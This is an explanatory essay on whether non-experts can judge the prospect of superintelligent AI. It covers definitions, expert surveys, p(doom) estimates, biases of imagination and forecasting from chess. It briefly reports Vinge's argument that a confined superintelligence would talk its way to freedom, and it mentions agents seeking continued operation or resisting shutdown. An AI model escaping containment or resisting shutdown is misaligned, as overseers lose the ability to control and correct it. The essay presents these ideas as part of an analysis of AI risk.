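# Can non-experts meaningfully assess the prospect of superintelligent AI?

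## What is being assessed, and who counts as an expert on it?

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. No one has built one. The idea goes back to the 1960s, and by the autumn of 2026 it was regularly in the news. Croxton (2026) wrote in Defense One, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Four days later, Euronews reported in *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) that some people wonder whether a new mathematical proof marks the beginning of superintelligence.

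Most of those readers, and most of the politicians who vote on AI laws, are non-experts, meaning they have no professional training in AI research, AI safety or forecasting. Whether a non-expert can hold a justified view about superintelligence depends partly on which claim the view is about and partly on whether anyone else is better placed to judge that claim.

### What the word covers

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave an early definition of superintelligent AI in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He described a machine that would far surpass even the cleverest person in every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is one such kind of work, so he expected the machine to design better ones, in what he called an intelligence explosion.

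The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every area, from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. The definition leaves open whether the intellect runs on a computer or on cultured brain tissue, and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are worse than a single brain at many others, such as holding a conversation in real time. His shorter 2014 definition is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats this wording.

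The bar for superintelligence depends on whether the system is compared with one person, the best person, or everybody working together. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a much higher bar than Bostrom's 1998 test. It requires a superintelligence to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

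The term "superintelligence" is often used for two other things. One is human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Genewein and colleagues take to mean roughly the ability of a median person on most cognitive tasks. The other is a system that is superhuman in a single field. For example, AlphaGo beat the best players of the board game Go and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but neither can do anything else.

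People now use "AGI" and "superintelligence" to mean quite different things. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes how the meaning of AGI has shifted since it was a term in technical papers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and RAND staff checked, use it for systems that can do most economically valuable work at human level or above. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used it for AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is already some way towards superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* criticizes executives for applying that word to present products. A layperson who reads that "AGI" or "superintelligence"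 is two years off learns very little without knowing which meaning the speaker intended.

Some sceptics object to the concept of superintelligence itself, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions and that a bat, a chess program and a diplomat cannot be ranked on a single scale. This is a fair objection to loose talk of machines "a thousand times smarter" than people, but a weaker one to Bostrom's definition, which compares performance field by field and needs no single scale. Genewein and colleagues do use a single scale, a theoretical score that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. They also concede that real systems can be jagged, performing far above people at one task and below them at the next. A jagged system with serious gaps is not a superintelligence, even if it far outperforms people at other tasks.

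AI systems are now extremely capable at what they do best. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day. Genewein and colleagues list other achievements from the same year. AI systems proved that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. They also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under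 two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Some of this work is still very expensive to run. Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to meet even their definition of human-level AGI.

### Five questions in one

"The prospect of superintelligence" covers at least five questions: whether it is possible, when it might come, what it would do, how dangerous it would be, and what people should do about it. Someone can know a great deal about one of these and very little about another.

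Whether superintelligent AI is possible is mainly a question for computer science, with some help from neuroscience. Bostrom's 1998 paper, for example, estimated the computing power of a human brain. He multiplied about 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and got roughly 10^17 operations a second. Another method, which scaled up from the retina, gave 10^14. With computers doubling in speed every 12 to 18 months, he concluded that the best supercomputers would match the brain's raw power sometime between 2004 and 2024. A layperson can check the multiplication, but it takes training to know whether a brain's chemistry matters to its thinking, or whether a neuron's signal is worth one operation or a thousand. The calculation also leaves out software entirely. Theory helps a little. The agent with the highest possible score on the scale that Genewein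 and colleagues use is uncomputable, so real machines can only approach that score, but nothing in the mathematics limits them to the human level.

Forecasters estimate dates from trends in computing power, investment and research, and their estimates depend heavily on what exactly they are dating. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median year was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of human labour. Those dates are three years old and are weak evidence of current opinion, but the 69-year gap within a single survey illustrates how much the definition matters. Sarma and colleagues add that even when the definition is held fixed, framing effects can shift such estimates by ten to fifteen years.

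Predicting what a superintelligence would do requires the theory of agency, which includes decision theory, game theory, and whatever experiments on present models can add. Good was modest about such predictions. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later machines, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Danger depends on the answers to all of the above and on how companies, armies and governments would behave. Researchers often state their view as a "p(doom)", a personal probability of catastrophe from AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects some of these. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts his at 0%. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano put theirs at about 50%, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put theirs close to 100%. The numbers do not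 all measure the same thing, because "doom" can mean human extinction, the permanent loss of human control, or the collapse of civilisation, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out.

Deciding what to do about the prospect of superintelligent AI is a matter of ethics and politics. Sarma and colleagues note that two decision-makers who accept the same forecasts may still choose differently, because they care about different outcomes, have different options and tolerate different amounts of risk. An engineer may know better than a nurse how likely a system is to fail, but not necessarily how much risk the nurse should bear for the sake of faster medical research.

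### The people called experts

Journalists and pollsters use "AI expert" for at least six kinds of people: machine-learning researchers, AI safety researchers, company leaders, forecasters, philosophers and economists.

Machine-learning researchers are the largest group and the most often surveyed. Katja Grace has run her survey of them four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. They know how present systems learn and where those systems fail, but many have not studied the arguments about superintelligence. Field asked 111 AI professionals how well they knew certain terms, and 63% of them (70% of the academics) had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that agents with very different goals will seek similar means, such as resources and continued operation. Yet *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, as first published in 2024, reported that between 38%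 and 51% of the machine-learning researchers surveyed, depending on the question, put the chance of human extinction or something about as bad at 10% or more.

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced systems under control. In Field's survey, they knew safety terms well and everyday machine-learning terms slightly less well. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI was 3.57 among industry staff, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. Field takes this to suggest that being unfamiliar with AI safety makes people less concerned. That may be true, but people who already worry about AI are also the ones who choose to work on its safety and learn its terms. The sample was also small, since only about one in ten of those invited replied, including at most roughly ten safety researchers, mainly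 from a single fellowship programme.

Company leaders have the advantage of seeing models before the public does, but they also raise money on the strength of their predictions. Sarma and colleagues report that in early 2026 some of these leaders expected AGI within one to four years.

Forecasters bring skill with probabilities rather than knowledge of AI. The best known are superforecasters, people with top records in tournaments of short-range forecasts, usually on world events. It is disputed how far that record carries over to AI. Economists study how quickly new technology spreads and what holds growth back. Philosophers supplied much of the vocabulary, and they specialise in checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Survey organisers decide for themselves who counts as an expert. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel called LEAP, whose *Wave 2* (2025)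 counts 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 think-tank staff as experts, and lists 58 superforecasters separately.

Who counts as an expert matters more for some questions than for others. Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. In every group, the median year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of human-level machines was between 2040 and 2050. But the average probability of existential catastrophe was 18% among people who had attended conferences on the theory of AI and 24% among those who had attended conferences on general AI, compared with 6% among members of a Greek AI association and 8% among the field's most-cited authors. The poll is too old to show what experts think now, and two of the groups had fewer than thirty respondents. Still, a newspaper could have reported a much higher or lower risk depending on which group it asked.

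### Why this is not like surgery

A patient who cannot follow a surgeon's reasoning can still have good grounds to trust the surgeon. The surgeon has done the operation before, the hospital has records of how many patients survived it, and colleagues notice poor results. No such evidence exists for superintelligence, because nobody has observed one or had the chance to learn from being wrong about one. Estimates of the danger rest on theoretical arguments and personal judgement about events that have never occurred, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* finds no standard method for turning those into a number. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting has no resolved forecasts with which to check anyone's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. They also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data,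 often reach very different conclusions.

No one has seen a superintelligence, but experts still know more than laypeople about the technology that would go into one. For example, a human expert needs decades of training, and the skill is lost when that person dies. Anyone with an AI system's files can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and run as many copies as the hardware allows. Genewein and colleagues list this among the advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power. Machine-learning researchers take it for granted, but a layperson may never have thought of it, and it changes what a superintelligence could be. Outsiders therefore have good reason to defer to researchers on facts like these, and weaker reason to defer to them on forecasts about extinction or the year 2040.

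### What a meaningful assessment would be

People assessing the prospect of superintelligent AI should do better than chance or mood, respond to evidence, and be honest about their uncertainty. This is a more useful standard than a surgeon's reliability, which experts would not meet either.

"Better than chance" has an exact meaning. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, while someone who says 80% about events that happen 80% of the time averages 0.16. Superintelligence will arrive at most once, so nobody can build up an average score on it, but people can score themselves on nearer questions. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium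 Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward. The Riemann hypothesis is one of them, and Alpöge announced his proof fourteen months later. Doing better than mood is a lower standard than doing better than chance. A person who expects catastrophe after a frightening film, and nothing at all after a chatbot gets a train timetable wrong, is judging by mood both times.

People can respond to evidence most easily if they have decided beforehand what would count. Sarma and colleagues suggest such triggers for governments, but a layperson can keep a similar list just as well. If AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or take over more than half of AI research, planners who assumed a long wait should revise that assumption. The translation of 500,000 lines of code comes close to meeting the software trigger.

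If an assessment has to be honest about uncertainty, some expert opinions fail along with many lay ones. By Bayes' rule, the new odds of a claim are the old odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, so odds of zero stay at zero whatever the evidence. Someone who literally means a p(doom) of exactly 0% could therefore never revise it, and the same is true of exactly 100%. "Somewhere between 5% and 40%, and I would go higher if models began to resist being switched off" is a better assessment than either, whether it comes from an expert or a non-expert.

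The question of what to do needs a slightly different test, because accuracy alone doesn't settle it. Two people who both put the danger at 10% may disagree about banning superintelligence and still both hold meaningful views. Each should be able to say which harms and benefits decided their position, and at what probability of danger they would change it.

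## If superintelligence is unimaginable, does that tell us anything about it?

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge first encountered superintelligence as a problem in writing fiction. In an early story, "Bookworm, Run!", he gave a chimpanzee a computer link that amplified its intelligence. The obvious sequel was about the first amplified human. Vinge never wrote it, but he tried something similar, which the magazine editor John Campbell rejected: "Sorry—you can’t write this story. Neither can anyone else."

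Vinge drew a much larger conclusion from this, in a passage that the wiki entry *Vinge law* reproduces. He thought that every writer who tries to create a greater intelligence has the same problem, and that once such intelligences exist, history will have reached "a place where extrapolation breaks down", which he called a singularity, and the world will pass beyond human understanding. Mark Twain could have predicted television in a way that a dog never could. In Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he described "an opaque wall across the future".

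The rejection letter is weak support for that conclusion. A story needs the character's actual thoughts, and authors can't write better thoughts than they can have, but that limit isn't evidence about whether such a character could exist. Vinge also thought some things about the future could be predicted. The same essay predicts that automation will take over higher and higher jobs, that competition will defeat any ban on superhuman machines, and that nobody will manage to keep such a machine locked up. To support the last prediction, he asks readers to imagine being shut in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would get about 2,700 years of thinking for each of the masters' days, and Vinge argues that the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that led to freedom. He doesn't say what the advice would be, and his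 argument doesn't depend on it.

Five years later, answering critics on the Extropians email list (1998), he put the claim more mildly. He wrote that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past, and that he liked speculating about what they might be.

### Three things people mean by "unimaginable"

Some people who call superintelligence unimaginable mean that they cannot picture it, which is a limit of their imagination. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, yet anyone can work out that it has 16 corners, because the number doubles with each added dimension (a line has 2, a square 4, a cube 8). Being unable to picture something counts against it only when the reason is a contradiction, as with a square circle. Bostrom's definition requires better performance than people's, field by field, which involves no obvious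 contradiction.

Parts of superintelligence are easy enough to picture. Vinge separates "weak superhumanity", which is a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which is a better kind of mind. He doubts that a dog's mind, sped up and given a thousand years of a dog's experience, would reach any human insight. Fiction has a similar division. According to *Vinge law*, the writer Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, so an author can fake speed fairly easily but not depth. A layperson who cannot picture strong superhumanity can still imagine a large staff of excellent engineers working around the clock at a hundred times the usual speed, which is a usable picture of a superintelligence, though probably an underestimate.

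Other people mean that they could not predict what a superintelligence would do next. This is true more or less by definition. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could name each of Deep Blue's moves in advance could play chess as well as Deep Blue. So detailed stories of how a superintelligence would get its way are almost certainly wrong in their details, and a safety plan that depends on guessing its moves is a bad one. The result may still be predictable, since Deep Blue's programmers were confident that it would try to win. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a smarter agent will do but fairly sure what its actions will achieve.

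In its most serious sense, "unimaginable" means that people could not understand a superintelligence even if it explained itself, as a dog could not follow an explanation of television. If that were so, people could never check its reasons or tell a good plan from a disastrous one. Philosophers call this kind of permanent inability "cognitive closure". But the claim needs separate evidence, because people can fail to picture or predict something and still understand it later. For example, chess players who would never have found a program's move can often see afterwards why it was good.

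People can easily slide from one meaning of "unimaginable" to another without noticing. Vinge's passage moves in a few lines from a story he couldn't write to a world nobody could understand.

### What imagining does to a probability

Psychologists have tested whether the ease of imagining an event affects how likely people think it is. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked some of 97 undergraduates to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who had imagined a Ford victory. Carroll then asked 93 undergraduates to imagine either a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the last championship. Students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation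 to a major bowl game, but the two groups' forecasts of the team's season record did not differ.

Nobody in these groups had learned anything new about Carter or the football team. Carroll attributes the shift to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Some of the students also had to explain how the imagined event came about, but this made no further difference.

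Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues found in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985, reissued 2012) that imagining a disease raised people's estimates of their own risk when the symptoms were easy to picture, but trying to imagine it lowered those estimates when the symptoms were hard to picture. If someone tries to imagine a superintelligence, fails, and feels reassured, the reassurance may therefore come from the difficulty of imagining it rather than from evidence that it is unlikely.

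*Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports a similar result from two experiments in which mock jurors read murder cases where the defendant attributed a DNA match to coincidence. Jurors gave this defence more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

But spelling out how an event might happen can also make it seem less likely. Across 13 experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people judge an outcome less likely once they learn the probabilities of the separate routes to it, each of which is smaller than the total. Suppose there were five routes to an AI catastrophe, each with a probability of 4%, and no two could happen together. The total probability is 20%, but a reader who sees five small numbers will tend to estimate a lower total unless they add them up.

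Difficulty imagining how others will behave can also make people more pessimistic about dealing with them. In *Difficulty of Imagining Others' Behaviors and Expectations About Future Interactions*, participants imagined how members of a group would react in various situations. Those given situations that were harder to imagine expected worse future interactions with the group, and the feeling of difficulty partly explained why. Since a superintelligence would be both an event and a stranger, the difficulty of imagining it may lead people to play it down or to fear it.

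These experiments are good evidence that ease of imagining can change how likely people think an event is, even when the facts have not changed. But none of them was about AI, and elections and illnesses are much more familiar than a new kind of mind. No one knows how much this effect shapes any one person's view of superintelligence.

### "Science fiction" and "it could do anything"

People who dismiss superintelligence often say "that's science fiction". But fiction is a poor guide to superintelligence, for the reason Campbell gave. Vinge advised writers to keep their supermen offstage, or to show them as children, in disguise or senile. In a later version of his essay, he admits that science fiction writers have "a bag of tricks" for keeping superhuman machines at a distance from the plot. The machines that do appear on screen are about as clever as their scriptwriters, so a viewer who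 finds them silly or terrifying has learned little about superintelligence.

People can also work with large numbers that they cannot picture. At a workshop in 1992, Vinge reports, one minority thought that the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude (a factor of a thousand) of the power of a human brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assume, in which case the gap might be ten orders of magnitude. The two estimates differ by a factor of ten million, but if computing power doubles every 18 months, they differ by only about 35 years. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or 15 years, and a ten-billionfold increase takes about 33, or 50 years. The trend might not last that long, and hardware is not intelligence. Still, a person with a pocket calculator can work out the size of this disagreement, which someone going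 by feel would get badly wrong.

Awe leads to the opposite mistake, going from "I can't imagine what it would do" to "it could do anything". The same person can have both reactions. In a forum post called *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?*, someone who is worried about AI and would like to feel that worry more strongly complains that projections beyond the singularity often become "unfathomable", but also calls the leap from a superhuman chess program to superhuman everything "laughably unrealistic".

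The post's remedy is to look for places with clear room for improvement. One of the fastest aircraft, NASA's X-43, reaches about 3.27 kilometres a second, while light in air travels at about 299,700. A greater intellect could surely build something faster than the X-43. It could also find security flaws that human programmers have missed. These predictions are modest, but we can make them without imagining the superintelligence itself.

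Even an unimaginable intellect would have limits. Unless physics is badly wrong, it could not get a message to the Moon in less than about 1.3 seconds. Nor could it beat a child who plays noughts and crosses perfectly. The claim that "it could do anything" is therefore false, and it would be useless even if true. A being that could do anything could kill everyone or cure everyone, so the claim gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. People who say that a superintelligence would be dangerous, or that it would be kind, need an argument about what it would want and what it could get.

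### Judging AI by what people find hard

Many people form their expectations by watching the AI systems they already use. This is better than relying on imagination, but they tend to interpret what they see as if the system were a person.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and the people 67%. Dreyfuss and Raux then paid participants to predict success on particular problems, either by a randomly chosen person (222 participants) or by ChatGPT (911 participants). For every ten percentage points by which a problem was harder for people, participants lowered their forecast by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. The correct adjustment for ChatGPT was roughly zero, because how hard people found a problem had no bearing on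 whether ChatGPT would solve it. Participants also overreacted to surprises, marking ChatGPT down most after it failed an easy problem and up most after it solved a hard one.

This habit can produce too much trust or too little. In a further experiment, participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either people or an AI system, and learned after each whether their choice had succeeded. People did better on the easy problems (78% against 66%) and the AI did far better on the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a featureless black box. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so these percentages are imprecise.

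Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents mistakes by a parenting chatbot that usually gave good answers, and found that the parents trusted it too little. All the mistakes were equally useless, but some were understandable (an answer about where to fit a car seat when the question was which brand to buy) and others were bizarre (an answer about baby food). Afterwards, 49% of the parents who saw understandable mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw bizarre ones.

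Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same habit on a larger scale. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 pairs of judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change anyone's judgement about the other. When people did generalise, they could be badly wrong. Llama 2, for example, correctly worked out an economic quantity but then failed at plain arithmetic.

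Vafa and colleagues then built a statistical model of how people generalise and used it to score eight language models on how well they matched people's expectations. GPT-4, the most capable, scored best when users needed only 50% confidence to rely on an answer, but came last by a small margin (0.379 against 0.392 for the best model) when they needed 99%. After seeing it do well, people wrongly concluded that they could rely on it in areas where it was not reliable enough.

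Later work complicates this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong, with the errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as the number of errors rose. People who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25. This difference could be due to chance, and Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger one. They suggest that people can cope with a tool that is very unlike a person if its pattern of errors is clear enough, as they do with pocket calculators.

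Users also misjudge AI systems in more everyday ways. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people expected AI help to save them 68.5 seconds on a set of short tasks, but it saved about 26 seconds on the difficult ones and no measurable time on the easy ones. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews evidence that people trust AI both too little and too much. In one experiment, people turned against a forecasting algorithm after seeing it work, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In another, unreliable AI advice left people three times less accurate and twice as confident.

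Most of these experiments used models that are now far out of date, and users have had time to learn since. But the results are about people, and they bear directly on two arguments that laypeople make about superintelligence. One is that a system that miscounts the letters in a word cannot be anywhere near superhuman. The other is that a system that proves the Riemann hypothesis must be able to do everything else. Both assume that an AI system's skills go together as they do in people. How a system does at hospital work is much better evidence of whether it can run a hospital than how it does at counting letters or proving theorems.

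*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This expectation is mistaken for today's systems, whose abilities are uneven, but it would be correct for a superintelligence, which by definition is far better than people at virtually everything.

### The best case for not believing it

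"I can't imagine it, so it won't happen" is a bad argument. A much better argument for doubting that superintelligence will arrive is that people have been predicting total transformations for a very long time, and nearly all of them have been wrong. Using this argument requires no technical knowledge, and forecasts of superintelligence provide examples. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1993, Vinge himself repeated a remark by the writer Charles Platt that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years.

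The website Boys Who Cried AI, in *Vernor Vinge*, marks Vinge's own forecast as a failure because his abstract said the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years", a deadline that passed in 2023. In the body of the essay, however, he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It seems fairest to call the abstract wrong and the forecast in the body still open.

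A record of failed prophecies can be turned into a rough probability using a rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace. If something has failed *n* times out of *n*, the chance of success next time is 1/(*n* + 2). Fifty failed prophecies of total transformation would give the next one a chance of 1 in 52, or about 2%, and two hundred would give it about 0.5%. There is no agreed list of such prophecies, and the estimate depends heavily on whether the list includes every doomsday sect or only forecasts about computers. Any sensible list gives a low number, though, so it is reasonable for a layperson to start from one.

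Odds of 1 to 51 are only a starting point. Evidence that is 20 times likelier if the prophecy is true than if it is false would raise them to 20 to 51, or about 28%. The estimate therefore depends on whether such evidence exists. Superintelligence differs from most prophecies of the end of the world because the people who predicted it named signs to watch for along the way. Vinge also named signs that he was wrong. He wrote that if there was to be no singularity, hardware improvements would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the complicated work of design. In 1998 he ranked this sort of failure, in which programmers never learn to manage complexity, as the second most likely future. The speed of individual processors did stall in the mid-2000s, but total computing power kept growing, and AI systems can now rewrite very large programs in another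 language. These developments count against the failure Vinge described, but they are weaker evidence about what happens next.

Disbelief is also more useful when it comes with specific reasons, because they are easier to answer than "I just don't buy it." In the 1998 debate on the Extropians email list, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that computers had become enormously faster over the century without much increase in the rate of economic growth, so faster machines alone were no reason to expect an explosion. He also complained that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it would be or why they expected it. The futurist Hal Finney tried to answer the first point by arguing that computers still did too small a share of all thinking.

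Past failed prophecies give us the most reason to doubt predicted dates and claims that everything will change at once. They give us much less reason to doubt that superintelligence is possible, because a forecast can miss its date by a century and still be right about what can be built. They give us the least reason to doubt predictions of human extinction. Every such prediction that people have been able to check has failed, but nobody would have survived to check one that came true, however dangerous the past was.

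## What can be predicted about an agent smarter than the predictor?

Failed prophecies bear on whether and when superintelligence will arrive, but not on what it would do. The nearest thing to evidence on that comes from board games, where programs have outplayed the best people for years and anyone can predict a result and check it. One example is Deep Blue's six-game match against Kasparov in May 1997, the subject of Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine* (2007).

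### Why nobody could name Deep Blue's next move

A spectator who could have predicted Deep Blue's moves could have played chess as well as Deep Blue, and hardly anyone can play that well. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the argument to any field too complicated for perfect play. The argument also applied to Deep Blue's programmers, who could build a program that played better than they did only by giving up the ability to predict its moves.

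A reader of that page objects that a patient person could carry out Deep Blue's instructions on paper. This is true in principle, but it would take far too long, and the person would be running Deep Blue rather than predicting it. The argument concerns what people can foresee without the machine's help. The argument matters for AI because whoever approves the design of a very capable system has to do so without knowing what it will do in each situation.

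Yudkowsky (2008) points out in *Expected Creative Surprises* that predicting a chess player's exact moves takes more than equal skill, because the predictor must also foresee the player's mistakes, which is a problem in psychology rather than chess. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, counts the unpredictability of intelligent systems among impossibility results.

A weak chess player can still predict some things about a much stronger player's moves. Yudkowsky, who played about two games a year, could guess that Kasparov was more likely to open with the king's pawn than with the king's knight's pawn, and that he wouldn't allow a checkmate on the next move. He was less sure that Kasparov wouldn't leave his queen open to capture, because there might be a reason for it that a weak player would miss. Even someone who knows nothing can be well calibrated. If there are 37 legal moves,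 an observer can give each a probability of 1 in 37, which is well calibrated because exactly one of them will happen, but almost useless for predicting which one.

### Why the winner is easier to predict than the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a friend drives the author to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The author can't predict whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, yet he is confident that it will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of the city and every turn were different, because he knows that the friend wants him to catch his flight, drives competently and knows the roads.

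One reader objected that we can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it, even when no intelligence is involved. Nobody can calculate the path of a ball through a pinball machine, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another reader replied that an observer can work out where the ball will end up from the chance of each bounce going left or right, but that predicting the result of Kasparov's game requires knowing that he is trying to win, as well as the probability of each move.

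Arbital makes the same point with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, an observer estimates the probability that Deep Blue will make each legal move. RandomBlue then picks its move at random using those probabilities. If the observer gives a queen sacrifice a 1% chance, RandomBlue sacrifices its queen one time in a hundred.

The observer's forecast of the next move is now the same for both players, but the forecast of the result is very different. Suppose the observer assigns a total probability of 5% to terrible moves on each turn. Over 40 turns, the chance that RandomBlue plays at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. Deep Blue doesn't choose its moves at random, so it never plays most of those terrible moves. Yudkowsky's essay describes an earlier version of this player, built from his guesses about Kasparov's moves. He expected to beat it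 easily because it would know no more chess than he did and would only sometimes choose the move he thought best, while he would choose it every time.

A surprising move that looks bad to the observer should also shift their forecast in opposite directions depending on who plays it. Suppose the observer thinks the obvious move would give White a 60% chance of winning and sacrificing the queen would give it 10%. If RandomBlue is White and sacrifices the queen, the observer has no reason to revise the 10%. If Deep Blue does it, the program must have rated the sacrifice above the obvious move, so an observer who trusts Deep Blue's judgement over their own should now put White's chances above 60%.

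Identical probabilities for every move can lead to different forecasts of the result because people can't work out how all the moves combine over a whole game, as a perfect reasoner would. They have a rough guess about each move and a separate belief that Deep Blue is good at winning, which contains information missing from their guesses about the moves. This gap makes Vingean uncertainty possible.

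Unpredictability alone is not a sign of intelligence, though. A chess player who moves at random is harder to predict than Deep Blue but loses to almost everybody. A program can also surprise people by considering options they find hard to think about, even if it is worse than they are overall. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* suggests that most anecdotes about surprising AI behavior can be read this way. A layperson learns very little about how capable an AI system is from hearing that it did something its makers hadn't foreseen, unless it also got a better result.

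### What a spectator can do with two numbers

Chess players have ratings, calculated from the results of their past games. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each expect 0.5. With a lead of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a lead of 800 points it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. In other words, every 400 points multiply the odds by ten.

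Longer contests are even easier to forecast. If the 400-point favourite wins 91% of games and there are no draws, they win a best-of-three match about 98% of the time. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess can do this calculation and make a good forecast of a game between two grandmasters without understanding the moves.

*Belief in Intelligence* compares Kasparov with an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. A weak player shown one position would guess the same move for either man. Believing that Kasparov is stronger only leads the weak player to predict that Kasparov will win. That belief comes from Kasparov's record against other players, and it could turn out to be false.

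A superintelligence has no rating because it has played no games against us, so the formula can't be used to calculate the probability that it would get its way. The reasoning behind the formula may still apply, but only if we know what the agent is trying to achieve, it is competent at everything that affects the result, its resources are roughly comparable with its opponent's, and better play than we already know is possible. Board games provide a test of each condition.

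### Goals, and room to improve

Predicting what a smarter agent will achieve depends most on knowing its goal. If programmers reversed the scoring of the world's strongest chess program, so that it preferred losing positions, it would be just as skilful but would lose nearly every game, often in ways no grandmaster would have thought of. Someone who knew only its old rating would predict almost every result wrongly. The risk of mistaking the goal was negligible with Deep Blue, because its programmers wrote down what counted as winning.

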